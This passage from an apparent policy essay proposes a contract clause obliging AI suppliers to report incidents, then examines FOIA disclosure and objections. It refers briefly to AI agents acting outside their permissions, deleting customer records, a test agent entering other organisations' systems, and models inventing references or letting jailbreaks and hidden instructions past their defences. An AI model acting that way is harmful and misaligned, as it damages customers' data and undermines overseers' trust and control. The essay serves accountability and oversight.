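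The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It says these exchanges have supported members' efforts to make their systems safer, but doesn't say how many there have been. The forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement between members isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

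Governments may create a more neutral recipient for incident reports. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong spoke of lessons from serious incidents, so the pilot might not accept reports of less serious ones.

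### A draft clause

The following clause combines these lessons with those from existing contracts. It is a starting point for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

1. **Events.** The supplier must notify the customer when it knows, or has reason to suspect, that an AI system it provides to the customer, or uses in its work for the customer, has:
   - acted outside its instructions or permissions;
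   - become materially less safe or less accurate;
   - produced a specific false or dangerous output, or a recurring kind of one, that the customer may be relying on; or
   - let an attack past at least one of its defences.

This duty applies even if the event harmed nobody.
2. **Urgent notice.** The supplier must give notice within 72 hours if the event altered, deleted or exposed the customer's data, or if the customer could still prevent harm by acting. It must give a full account within 30 days.
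3. **Ordinary notice.** The supplier must give notice of any other event in paragraph 1 within 10 days.
4. **Tests and summaries.** The supplier must test the safety and accuracy of each new version and keep its logs for a year. Every three months, it must state how many attacks its defences blocked and what minor faults it found, or that it found none.
5. **Good faith.** If the supplier reports an event fully and on time, the customer may not end the contract or withhold payment because of it, unless the event was deliberate, caused the customer a loss or repeated an earlier one. For each late notice, the supplier owes 5% of the annual fee. The customer may end the contract if the supplier conceals an event.
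6. **Model providers.** The supplier must seek the same promises from any company that provides its model and pass on the faults that customers report. If that company refuses, the supplier must tell the customer before signing.
7. **Shared record.** Once the supplier has fixed the fault, or after 90 days if that comes first, either party may send a record to a shared incident database, despite any confidentiality term. The record must name the model and version. It must not identify the customer or any individual, or include personal data, trade secrets or instructions for repeating an attack.

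The trigger depends on what the system did, not on a breach of security. As under the EU's model clauses, the deadline can run from a complaint even if the supplier never investigates. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automatic monitors.

Which of the two deadlines applies depends on whether the incident has harmed the customer's data or the customer can still act to limit the problem. Statutes sort incidents by harm, but a customer most needs a quick warning while it can still switch off a faulty system. The 72-hour limit matches the US defence clause, and the full account has a separate deadline because contractors under that clause have failed to follow up.

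The quarterly summary addresses the problem of silence in Dye's model, because a supplier that writes "none" after finding a fault has made a false statement. A customer with access to the logs can check that statement.

The payment for late notice doesn't depend on loss, so it also applies to near misses. On a $1 million contract the payment is $50,000, so if a notice costs $5,000 to prepare, reporting costs less on average than staying silent when the chance of discovery is above 10%. On a $20,000 contract the payment is only $1,000, less than the notice costs, so the incentive to report has to come from the threat of termination. US courts might not enforce a much larger payment, since they generally reject sums that are out of proportion to any likely loss.

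Information has to travel both up and down the supply chain. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported product problems went to the retailer or service provider and 26% to the manufacturer. A software firm may therefore hear about a model's faults before the developer does. When the developer finds the fault first, the two deadlines run one after the other, so an urgent warning could take six days to reach the customer.

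### The five test cases under the clause

| Case | What the clause requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, the weakened update | Notice within 72 hours while the customer still uses the update | The supplier's tests don't reveal the change |
| B, the deleted records | Notice within 72 hours, even if the records are stock lists | The supplier argues that the agent followed its instructions |
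| C, the false references | Notice to the client within 72 hours, if its contract with the consultancy has the clause | Nobody at the consultancy checks the references |
| D, the blocked hijack | A number in the next summary, or notice within 10 days if the attack passed one defence | The customer learns nothing about a new technique that the first defence stopped |
| E, the stray test agent | Nothing | The affected organisation has no contract with the developer |

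In the false references case (C), the client needs the clause in its own contract with the consultancy. The same clause in the consultancy's contract with its AI vendor would cover a recurring fault that the vendor knows about, but the vendor would notify only the consultancy.

The clause doesn't cover the stray test agent (E) because the developer wasn't providing it to any customer. A customer could add a duty for the developer to warn any organisation whose systems its agents enter. A private customer would have little reason to pay for this or enforce it, but a government might.

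The clause also can't help when the supplier never notices an event. Paragraph 7 permits but does not require the parties to send a record, so the public hears of an event only if one of them chooses to send one.

### When notice to a government becomes public

If the customer is a government, outsiders may be able to obtain the notice without either party's permission. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), for example, a journalist could request every notice of a weakened safeguard that suppliers have sent a federal agency under GSA's clause. The agency generally has 20 working days to decide, although many requests take much longer. If people request the same record three times, the agency generally has to post it online.

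The main obstacle is an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information given without such an assurance also qualifies. Most vendors keep unpublished faults private, so they have a strong argument that the exemption applies.

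Agencies normally let a company object before they release information it may consider confidential, and the company can sue to prevent the release. But an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In a notice about the weakened update, the agency might black out the test results and release the date and the name of the product. A researcher could count the notices the agency had received even if they were heavily redacted.

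A government buyer can make disclosure more likely by stating in the contract that the product, the date, the type of event and whether the fault persists are not confidential, and by asking for a separate public version of each notice. The supplier would then struggle to claim an assurance of privacy for those facts.

In the UK, a public body that withholds information to protect commercial interests must also find that the public interest favours secrecy, a test that the US exemption lacks. The public-records exemptions in California's and New York's frontier AI laws probably don't cover a notice that a vendor sends a city under an ordinary contract. The public might therefore be able to read about a lesser incident in a city's chatbot even though reports of critical incidents at frontier developers are exempt from disclosure.

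FOIA applies only to records that an agency holds. If a supplier gives notice by phone and nobody writes it down, there is no record to request. A public buyer should therefore require written notice.

### Objections to the clause

Too many reports could hide the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions cause this and says voluntary sharing suits near misses better. Its members would have to send many of the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow reporting duty, but the problem is real. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, roughly one for every 280. It can find the important reports because it employs specialists to read them all, which few AI customers could afford. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that reporting systems for agents need filters in case they receive large numbers of spurious reports.

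The quarterly summary spares the customer separate notices of routine events, but a nervous supplier might still report every odd answer to avoid the late-notice payment. The parties could reduce over-reporting by listing examples of reportable events and reviewing the list after the first few summaries. A stricter filter could miss harms that, as Sidhu and colleagues note, look insignificant one at a time and become severe only in aggregate.

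Small vendors would find the clause harder to follow than large ones. A vendor has to pay for tests and logs even in a year without incidents. Notices add costs only when something goes wrong, and the paperwork can grow with the severity of the incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues on these grounds that reporting is relatively inexpensive. A vendor might also face a different clause from each customer. Something similar has happened in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

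A standard form would let a vendor with 40 customers send nearly the same summary to all of them. For low-risk products, buyers could also accept the model developer's test results. A small vendor is unlikely to get a large developer to accept new terms, so paragraph 6 requires it only to ask and to be open about a refusal. This protects the vendor but leaves its customers unaware of faults that only the developer knows about.

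Early disclosure can also help attackers. If a vendor tells 500 customers how a hidden instruction got past its defences, one of them may leak the method before a fix is ready. The urgent notice should therefore leave out the method and describe the effect and what the customer can do, such as disconnecting the assistant from email. Software researchers follow a similar practice when they give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it.

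Waiting for a repair works less well for a model's behaviour. Wei and Heim point out that developers can patch many security flaws, but that unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A developer could keep reducing how often a model invents references without ever stopping it completely. The 90-day limit in paragraph 7 prevents an unfinished repair from keeping the record private indefinitely, but it may mean that some faults are published while attackers can still use them.
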